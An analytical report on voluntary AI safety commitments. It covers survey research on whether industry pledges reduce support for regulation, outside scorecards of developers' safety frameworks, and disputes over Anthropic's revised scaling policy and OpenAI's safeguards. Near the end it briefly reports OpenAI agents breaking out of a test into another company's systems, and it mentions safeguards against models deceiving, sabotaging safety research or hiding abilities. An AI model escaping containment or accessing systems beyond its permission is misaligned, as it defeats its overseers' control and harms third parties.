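One plausible reason is that a law is obviously useful while any company refuses to cooperate. It would bind the holdouts, and officials may also think it unfair for a few companies to escape costs that their competitors have accepted. Once every company has joined, the remaining case for a law is that the voluntary measures are too weak, and the officials in the earlier sample paid little attention to how strong the measures were. An industry that wants to avoid regulation therefore has good reason to recruit its last reluctant members, even if it has to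 weaken the programme to get them.

As a rough calculation, suppose that activists, citizens and officials carry equal weight in a decision about whether to regulate. Before any voluntary action, their average support is about 54 out of 100, slightly in favour. Shallow action by the whole industry lowers the average to about 43, and deep action lowers it to about 40, so either is enough to shift the average against regulation. Because deep action lowers support by only another three points, an industry that cared only about avoiding regulation would have little reason to go beyond shallow action.

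The weights in this calculation are arbitrary. If activists counted for more, support would presumably start higher and might stay above 50. An average score also differs from a share of the vote, although Malhotra and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they measured support as the percentage of people who backed each regulation.

The survey results from officials also warrant some caution. About 9% of those the researchers emailed completed the first survey, and about 6% completed the second. Three-quarters of the first group and four-fifths of the second worked in local government, often as council members. Only about 100 of the first group worked in federal government, although Malhotra and colleagues found that the effects differed little between levels of government.

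### When the law would require the same thing

Dana and Nadler reached a different result. In two studies, they found that public support for legislation can increase after companies announce that they have adopted a contested practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

The American Bar Foundation, which helped fund the work, gives examples in *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*. One is whether McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens affects its customers' support for a law banning the cages. Another is whether people become more likely to accept that climate change is real, and to support climate policy, when a major energy company acknowledges it and promises to cut its emissions. An energy company has an obvious interest in denying the problem, so its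 admission might persuade people who would ignore an environmental group.

Differences between the laws studied may explain the two findings. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would make everyone adopt the practice the companies had already chosen. If McDonald's can manage without eggs from caged hens, a law requiring other restaurants to do the same looks practical, and it costs McDonald's little. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary step. A company that uses more recycled plastic offers a milder remedy than a ban on plastic containers, without showing that the country could do without them. People who had supported a ban only for lack of a better option could now settle for the milder remedy.

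The difference in method and the politics of the particular issues may also matter. But a voluntary programme could plausibly strengthen the case for a law that copies it while weakening the case for one that goes far beyond it.

### Do accusations restore the demand?

Nobody in Malhotra and colleagues' scenarios disputed what the companies were doing, although in real politics somebody usually does. Kolcava asked whether critics could reverse the effect of a voluntary programme by accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating or inventing their environmental achievements.

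He surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in November and December 2019. Half of the study concerned retailers and disposable plastic, and the other half car importers and greenhouse gas emissions. One group read a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure. A second read about the companies' voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, or almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third read about the same efforts and then an accusation in the form of a magazine article. The plastic article argued that replacing plastic with paper made no ecological sense, and that retailers were selling their customers a clear conscience.

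The accusations lowered belief that the companies' measures were effective by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text, and made people more likely to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. But they barely changed support for regulation. On average, people who had read an accusation were no more likely than those who had read the neutral text to want companies to publish formal reports on their progress, or to want a law that drastically reduced the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

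The accusation against car importers was an exception and raised support for mandatory reporting by about a quarter of a point. People on the political right, and those who cared less about the environment, also tended to become more favourable to regulation after reading an accusation. People on the left did not, which Kolcava suggests is because they already wanted regulation and suspected the companies. Support for a law on disposable products averaged 5.1 out of 7 even in the neutral group, which left limited room for it to rise. In the plastic half of the study, accusations also led people to place more of the responsibility on consumers, so some may have concluded that they should buy fewer packaged salads rather than that Parliament should act.

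Support for regulation did not fall significantly in the group that read only the favourable text either. A fall of 10 points on the American scale would be about 0.6 on the Swiss one. Support for the strict law fell by only 0.13 in the plastic half of the study and rose by 0.14 in the car half, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The readers noticed the voluntary efforts, since they rated them stronger than the neutral group did, but they did not think the measures were any more effective.

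One possible reason Americans responded to voluntary action when the Swiss largely didn't is that the Americans had less to take on trust, though the countries and the laws also differed. Malhotra and colleagues asked Americans to suppose that every company in an industry had agreed to a specific step. The Swiss in Kolcava's study read companies' descriptions of themselves as pioneers and their promises of later results, and had to decide how much to believe.

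### Would AI safety promises have the same effect?

AI developers' promises resemble the Swiss text more than the American scenarios. Companies promise to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do. People are also suspicious of the companies' motives, as Verasight found when it asked about their proposals for regulation. An AI safety promise would therefore probably reduce support for a law by less than the 10 points that Malhotra and colleagues found among citizens, at least among people who considered whether to believe it.

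However, distrust might matter less than it appears to. In the seven-country survey, support for AI regulation was associated with seeing AI as a high risk but not with distrust of technology firms, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link with trust in government either. Another survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), by contrast, found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of both softer and stronger regulation. It also suggests that people with high trust in AI itself may be less willing to accept government intervention.

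These are correlations, so they cannot show what would happen if a promise changed someone's opinion. But they suggest that a promise could reduce the demand for regulation by making the technology seem less dangerous, even if it didn't improve anyone's opinion of the company. A promise could also increase that demand. When a company publishes a frontier safety framework, it tells readers that it has safeguards, but also that it thinks its products might one day help someone make a biological weapon. Some readers will not have considered that before, and they may see the document as a reason for a law.

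The type of law probably also matters. Many proposals for AI regulation would require roughly what the leading developers have already promised, such as testing models before release and publishing a safety framework. These proposals resemble the laws that Dana and Nadler studied, and a company that opposes one has to explain why it objects to a duty it claims to fulfil already. A ban on building more powerful AI is more like a ban on plastic containers. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative was mandatory safety measures rather than no regulation, so many people will give up a drastic measure if they can have a milder one. But the milder measure in that question was compulsory, and a voluntary one might not have satisfied them.

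Breadth is harder to judge in AI than in tuna fishing. Malhotra and colleagues told their respondents exactly how much of the industry had stayed out, but someone who reads that "leading AI companies" have signed a pledge may well assume that these are all the companies that matter, and may never learn which ones are missing. A legislator whose staff follow the subject might know that some signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no framework. The public could therefore see the same pledge as broader than legislators do.

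Companies that don't join also matter more in AI than in fishing. If 95% of tuna fishing companies leave part of the ocean alone, they achieve most of what the whole industry would. But even if 95% of AI developers refuse to release a model that can help make a biological weapon, the other 5% can still release one. The officials who kept more of their support for a law until every company had joined would have had an even better reason to do so with AI.

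Some researchers would welcome voluntary commitments as a substitute for regulation. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, warn that regulating a technology nobody understands well could stifle it and deprive society of some of its benefits. In their model, developers racing to build AI can choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and those who break it face sanctions from their peers or an institution. The model produces socially beneficial outcomes in all the short-term races the researchers considered.

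But the sanctions are an essential part of the proposal, and the White House commitments of 2023 had none. Wang and colleagues also note that the signatories meant those commitments to last only until regulation took over. Anyone who reads that far will see that the companies anticipated a law, which was not true of the imaginary fishing companies.

The effect could also change over time. The environmental researchers measured opinions shortly after people had read a few paragraphs, whereas AI companies have been making promises since 2023, through changes of government and several serious incidents. Americans still wanted regulation by large margins in 2026, after three years of promises, but nobody knows how strong that demand would have been without the promises.

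An inexpensive experiment could come closer to an answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about an AI safety pledge, the same pledge followed by criticism from an independent assessor, or something unrelated. They could also vary how many developers had signed and tell some readers which had not. They would then need to measure support for at least two laws, one that made the pledge compulsory and one that went much further, because a pledge might raise support for the first and lower it for the second. State legislators and congressional staff would be harder to recruit than voters, but their responses would be more useful because they decide whether a bill advances.

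## How do outside assessors score the promises, and what do they find?

Outside researchers and campaigners have graded the companies' promises, and the grades can look contradictory. OpenAI has received 83% from one group, 33% from another and a C from a third.

These assessors were answering different questions, including whether a company kept its promises and whether the promises were any good. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing can keep its word without testing anything, while a promise to stop building a dangerous model is far more valuable, but the company may not keep it. The 83% reflects how much evidence OpenAI had published that it was keeping the White House commitments of 2023. The 33% is a judgement of its safety framework as written. The C covers its safety practices in general, including some it never promised.

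### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no questions to what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point on a question if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. It got no point if the documents were unclear or didn't address the question. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and other people's analysis, so they counted only evidence that the companies had chosen to publish.

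Anthropic's score shows how the points add up.

| Commitment | Points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Staff and outside experts attacked its models, covering the required risks |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | It gave a US government institute access to new models and belonged to an industry forum |
| Model weight security | 2 of 3 | It described its security and a programme against insider threats, but not who could reach the weights |
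| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | It ran a reward scheme that covered its models |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | It made no audio or image models, so it got the points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | It published its models' abilities, limits and test results |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | It got credit for safety research and child protection, but not for privacy or its trust and safety team |
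| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses taught people to use its own product, and nothing else qualified |

Anthropic scored 24 out of 30 points (80%), second only to OpenAI's 25. Four of Anthropic's points were for marking a kind of content it did not produce. Without that commitment, it would have scored 20 out of 26 (77%), level with Google, which does make image models. Half of the points Anthropic lost had little to do with dangerous models. They were for supporting work on problems such as cancer, training students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI, which none of the 16 companies had done to the researchers' satisfaction.

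OpenAI lost one of its five points for not reporting limitations specific to its model, although 12 other companies had reported theirs. It also showed no programme for detecting insider threats.

Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025, though the average is 53% or 54% in other versions of the paper. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

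The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the date of signing probably mattered little in itself. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Six of the first seven were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average.

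Companies also earned points just for belonging to the forum, because the researchers counted membership as a way of sharing information. But this could explain only about 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

### What a zero means

The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A zero means that the researchers found too little evidence, not that they found a company's weights unprotected. The commitment on weights did not require published proof, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that the commitment made little sense for signatories that largely did not develop models.

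The second-worst failing the researchers highlight is on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the companies averaged 34% and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them about the reward. Silence probably means that the company had no suitable scheme, so this score is stronger evidence of a broken promise than the lower score for the worst failing.

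High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half made no audio or image models. The eight that did still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

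Two of the researchers scored every question independently and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 cases by discussion. That is about seven disagreements per company, each worth more than three percentage points of the company's score. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of which company did better, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by differences in the researchers' judgement.

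One disagreement seems to remain unresolved in the published paper. A table gives Palantir full marks on weight security, but the text lists it among the companies with none. The full marks raise the average for that commitment from 17% to 23%, the figure given in the body of the paper, and Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%.

Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of them. Meta said it had shared information by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting, but they required information sharing to go beyond public material. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic had a web page that matched each of its commitments to what it had done. The researchers recommended that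 other companies do the same, but they did not accept the page as proof that Anthropic had met their standard.

### Are the frameworks any good?

Wang and colleagues accepted the White House commitments as written. To judge whether a promise is a good one, an assessor needs a standard from outside the promise itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

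They assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks; analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable; reducing them through safeguards; and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 on every criterion, weighted the criteria within each area by importance, and weighted the four areas equally. They ignored system cards and other documents.

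| Company | Score, % | What its framework contained |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90 | Yearly outside audits of compliance, plus outside advice on testing and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75 | Outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | 50 | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed the framework |
| Cohere | 25 | Outside attempts to break into its systems and attack its models |
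| Meta | 10 | A possible role for outside experts, with no commitment to an audit |

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Ten of the 12 companies got at least half marks for describing how they would decide whether to build or release a model. But all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, seven scored zero on internal audit, and almost none had a process for discovering dangers not already on their lists.

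Vague wording lowered many scores. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit to a company that "may consider" pausing development than to one that said it would pause, because the first remains free not to. They concluded that the frameworks might work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

A company might object that it is unfair to compare a young industry with one that has been learning from accidents for decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. So they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. (The paper's summary gives 51%, apparently because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis.)

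This comparison answers much of the objection, especially on governance. A company that adopted the best existing governance provisions would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Appointing a risk committee or commissioning an audit requires no scientific breakthrough, and at least one competitor has already committed to each. On risk analysis, adopting the best existing provisions would earn only 39%, so companies may not yet know how to do much better.

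The 54% is probably somewhat generous, because taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also picks up any marks that the assessors awarded too generously. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI, the assessors' own organisation, had helped to write G42's framework. That framework came third overall and scored 90% for its risk committee, where no other company got more than 25%. The marks may still be right, since a yearly outside audit is plainly a stronger promise than none, but the standard that other companies could supposedly reach depends partly on a document that SaferAI had worked on.

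Cohere explained in its framework that it had left out the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because research on that risk was still immature and often lacked a clear theory of how harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions, though someone who shares Cohere's view of the research might think a narrow framework more honest than one full of speculative dangers.

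### How weights change a ranking

An overall score also depends on how much each area counts. Suppose company A scores 60 on safeguards and 20 on governance, while company B scores 30 and 40. If the two areas count equally, A leads by 40 to 35. If governance makes up three-quarters of the total, B leads by 37.5 to 30 on the same scores.

The same thing could happen at the top of the real ranking. Anthropic led OpenAI by 34% to 33% because it scored 49% on governance and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance counted for 10% of the total and the other areas for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 31%. Readers who think good governance makes a company keep its other promises would prefer the original order, while those who mainly want to know what tests and safeguards a company has promised might prefer the second.

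The White House scores also depend on how the questions are weighted. Google beat Microsoft by 77% to 73% when each of the 30 questions counted equally. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%, partly because it did better on rewards for reporting flaws, which had only two questions and so had little weight in the original total.

### The AI Safety Index

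The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including public documents, test results and a questionnaire it sent to the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, among them risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and plans for preventing a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

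Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, up from a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) got a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Companies did worst on preventing a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, where none got more than a D+ and six of the nine failed.

The reviewers had complaints about safety frameworks similar to those of Stelling and colleagues, finding that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. They recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also criticised several leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

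The institute's own views affect what the index counts. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and another is how it has engaged with proposed safety laws. The current edition also added military use of AI. A company could therefore keep all its safety promises and still lose marks for its political positions or military customers. Many readers will want this information, but it means the overall grade is not a record of kept promises.

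Having outside experts assign the grades gives some protection against the institute's bias, but the institute chose both the indicators and the panel. The panel included academic computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ or some gave it a B and others a D.

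Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire, and they also received the five highest grades. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. But the index also counts a response in a company's favour, and the answers let companies supply evidence that reviewers would otherwise lack.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the scores of companies that appeared in at least two of the assessments. The last two columns show each company's grades from the *AI Safety Index*, first overall and then for its safety framework alone.

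| Company | White House commitments, % | Framework, % | Overall grade | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 | C+ | B- |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77 | 20 | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 | – | – |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 | – | – |
| Meta | 67 | 21 | D+ | C- |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 | – | – |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16 | F | D |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in all three assessments. But the assessments overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. They each relied heavily on what companies had published, which favored companies that publish a lot. The index's four framework indicators also have the same names as Stelling and colleagues' four areas, so the panel was probably looking for many of the same things.

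The absolute scores reflect the assessors' standards more than they reflect the companies. Anthropic's framework received 34% from one team and a B- from another, though 34% would not normally earn a B-. The assessors also graded different versions of the framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute wanted Anthropic to reverse part of the new version.

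Raters disagree most clearly about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework slightly ahead because it was more specific about how a model might cause a disaster and about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. The reviewers for the index preferred Google DeepMind's framework and gave the company a higher overall grade. Stein-Perlman, who assessed the companies for AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of evidence that other raters use, such as safety research and system cards. Someone choosing between the two companies would have to decide whether a firmer promise or a longer record of safety work better predicts what a company will do next.

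None of these methods can reliably separate what a company does from what it discloses. xAI, for example, lost no points in Stelling and colleagues' scoring for releasing a model without the system card it had promised, because they graded only the text of its framework. A company could also raise its framework score by changing "may" to "will", without altering anything its engineers do. The change would still give outsiders a clearer promise to hold the company to, but it would expose the company to accusations of breaking that promise, so a company might prefer to keep its flexibility and accept a low score.

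Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence, and that companies report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. Companies would then have less excuse for disclosing nothing, but they would still be writing the reports themselves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent auditing, an outsider cannot distinguish a careful company that explains itself badly from a careless one that writes well. An evaluator with access to a company's internal records might be able to, but none of the 12 companies had committed in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

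## What happens when a developer changes or is accused of breaking a commitment?

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety frameworks scored highest, both faced disputes over them in February 2026. A watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. Two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its framework, which was to stop training models it could not make safe.

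Breaching a commitment, revising it, interpreting it generously and meeting it late call for different criticism, though they can all look like broken promises. A company breaches a commitment if it does something it promised not to do while the promise still stands, and a critic only has to show that the act contradicts the promise. If a company openly revises a commitment, the critic has to argue that the new version is worse or that people had relied on the old one. If a company interprets a vague clause generously, the drafting is partly at fault, and clearer wording would prevent a repeat. If a company publishes a safety report late, the harm depends on what happened in the meantime, such as whether thousands of people were using a model that no outsider could assess.

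### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, set out in more detail what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from service or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

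Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk for the world. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing safeguards. The second contains most of the stronger safeguards that future models would need, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

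Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

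Suppose Anthropic has trained a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that it is safe, while a careless rival is a month behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. But it must publish a report explaining why the benefits justify the risk. If the rival's behaviour is a major part of the argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy changes, must both approve the report.

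Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to pause by default. Anthropic could have used the footnote to avoid pausing, so it might still have released the same model. But it would have had to depart openly from its own rule, giving people outside the company a clear moment to object.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that later models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a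 RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the company's model weights from foreign states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought a pause by one company would probably look like a false alarm, because nobody could yet show convincingly that the danger was real.

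Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

This is a good argument against the old policy, because a promise to stop at a threshold is worth little if it tempts the company to avoid recognizing that it has reached the threshold. But the new policy tempts Anthropic to believe that its rivals are close behind, because it must delay if it is clearly ahead. Outsiders can at least test Anthropic's released models, but they have no way to inspect its rivals' unreleased ones, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack information about them too.

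### The critics' case

Anthropic announced the change itself, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported it a day later. Gallagher cites a July 2024 article by two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

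Much of the anger was about trust. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and the footnote had been roughly the same since 2024, while the 2023 version had a narrower exception for an extreme emergency. But few people read footnotes, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how much the company had benefited from people who acted on its promises.

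The footnote is a weak answer to anyone who took a job at Anthropic, or defended the company to a legislator, because of its promise to pause. Their complaint would be valid even if version 3.0 were the better policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a more detailed assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund were most worried about the loss of the pause commitment. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Governments would also probably pay attention if a leading developer stopped work because its model was too dangerous, whereas they might ignore a long report in which the company called the risk high and carried on.

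They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it released very capable models. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and it had promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it used only internally. Williams and Freund had never thought the company was likely to pause. They thought it was better for a company that would not keep a promise to say so than to leave the promise in place and find an excuse later.

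That is persuasive about Anthropic's honesty but less reassuring about voluntary commitments in general, because it means informed observers did not expect Anthropic to keep the strongest promise any developer had made.

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in April, but neither revision restored the duty to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) records that the first revision defined the threshold for automated research more precisely, after readers had pointed out unclear wording, and stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The second, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

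### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI wrote in an update to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

It attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

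OpenAI published the provision itself, and reporters noticed it the same day. The revision was made openly and broke no promise, but its conditions could allow much weaker safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards deserve 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's deserve 20. OpenAI could drop to 25 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met. It could reason that a dangerous ability was already available elsewhere, so offering it with weaker safeguards would add little risk.

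The idea came from METR rather than from OpenAI or another company. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested that developers write in some flexibility in case cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. But METR wanted a developer to exhaust its other options first, including lobbying intensively for regulation, and to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI's conditions include a public announcement but don't require the company to lobby for regulation.

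By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on competitors' actions. One of its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". If every leading developer may relax its safeguards in response to the least careful one, a single reckless company can influence them all.

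### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but was treating it as though it had and "activating the associated safeguards".

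Five days later the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put some of those safeguards in place before the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI might also have broken a Californian law, in force since January, that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

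OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra protection was necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

The two sides disagreed about whether one condition was enough to trigger the protection or both were required. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but needs constant direction is less likely to go rogue. But OpenAI published the clarification with the disputed model, so nobody outside the company could have relied on it beforehand. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

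Another weakness of OpenAI's reading is that a safeguard may never come into force if it depends on an ability nobody can measure well. According to Gallagher, the company acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, but maintained that the model had not shown this ability in the indirect tests it did have. OpenAI gave the model the benefit of the doubt on autonomy, even though it had assumed the worst and added safeguards on cybersecurity, where its evidence was also inconclusive.

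The case fits the category of a vague clause read generously, but it was a breach if Mowshowitz and Adler are right. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general could investigate afterwards, but his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no official finding appears to have followed. Even a successful case might not have cost OpenAI much, since Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and the company's value at $730 billion.

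The same framework caused another argument in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, agreed that it looked that way and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. His question mattered because OpenAI had promised that at that level it would have safeguards in place before continuing development, not merely before release.

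This time the evidence came from an accident, and without the break-in, outsiders would have had little reason to ask how dangerous an unreleased model was.

### Late reports and a missed limit

The best-known complaint about timing concerns Google. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). It had promised at the White House to publish reports on all significant new models, and in Seoul to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it had little detail.

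That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Neither set of promises had a deadline for reports, so Google could argue that an experimental model did not need a report yet, even though the public was already using it. The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about those three weeks, but a weaker case that Google had broken a specific rule. Their letter arrived four months after the card, so it could affect only the next release.

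A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

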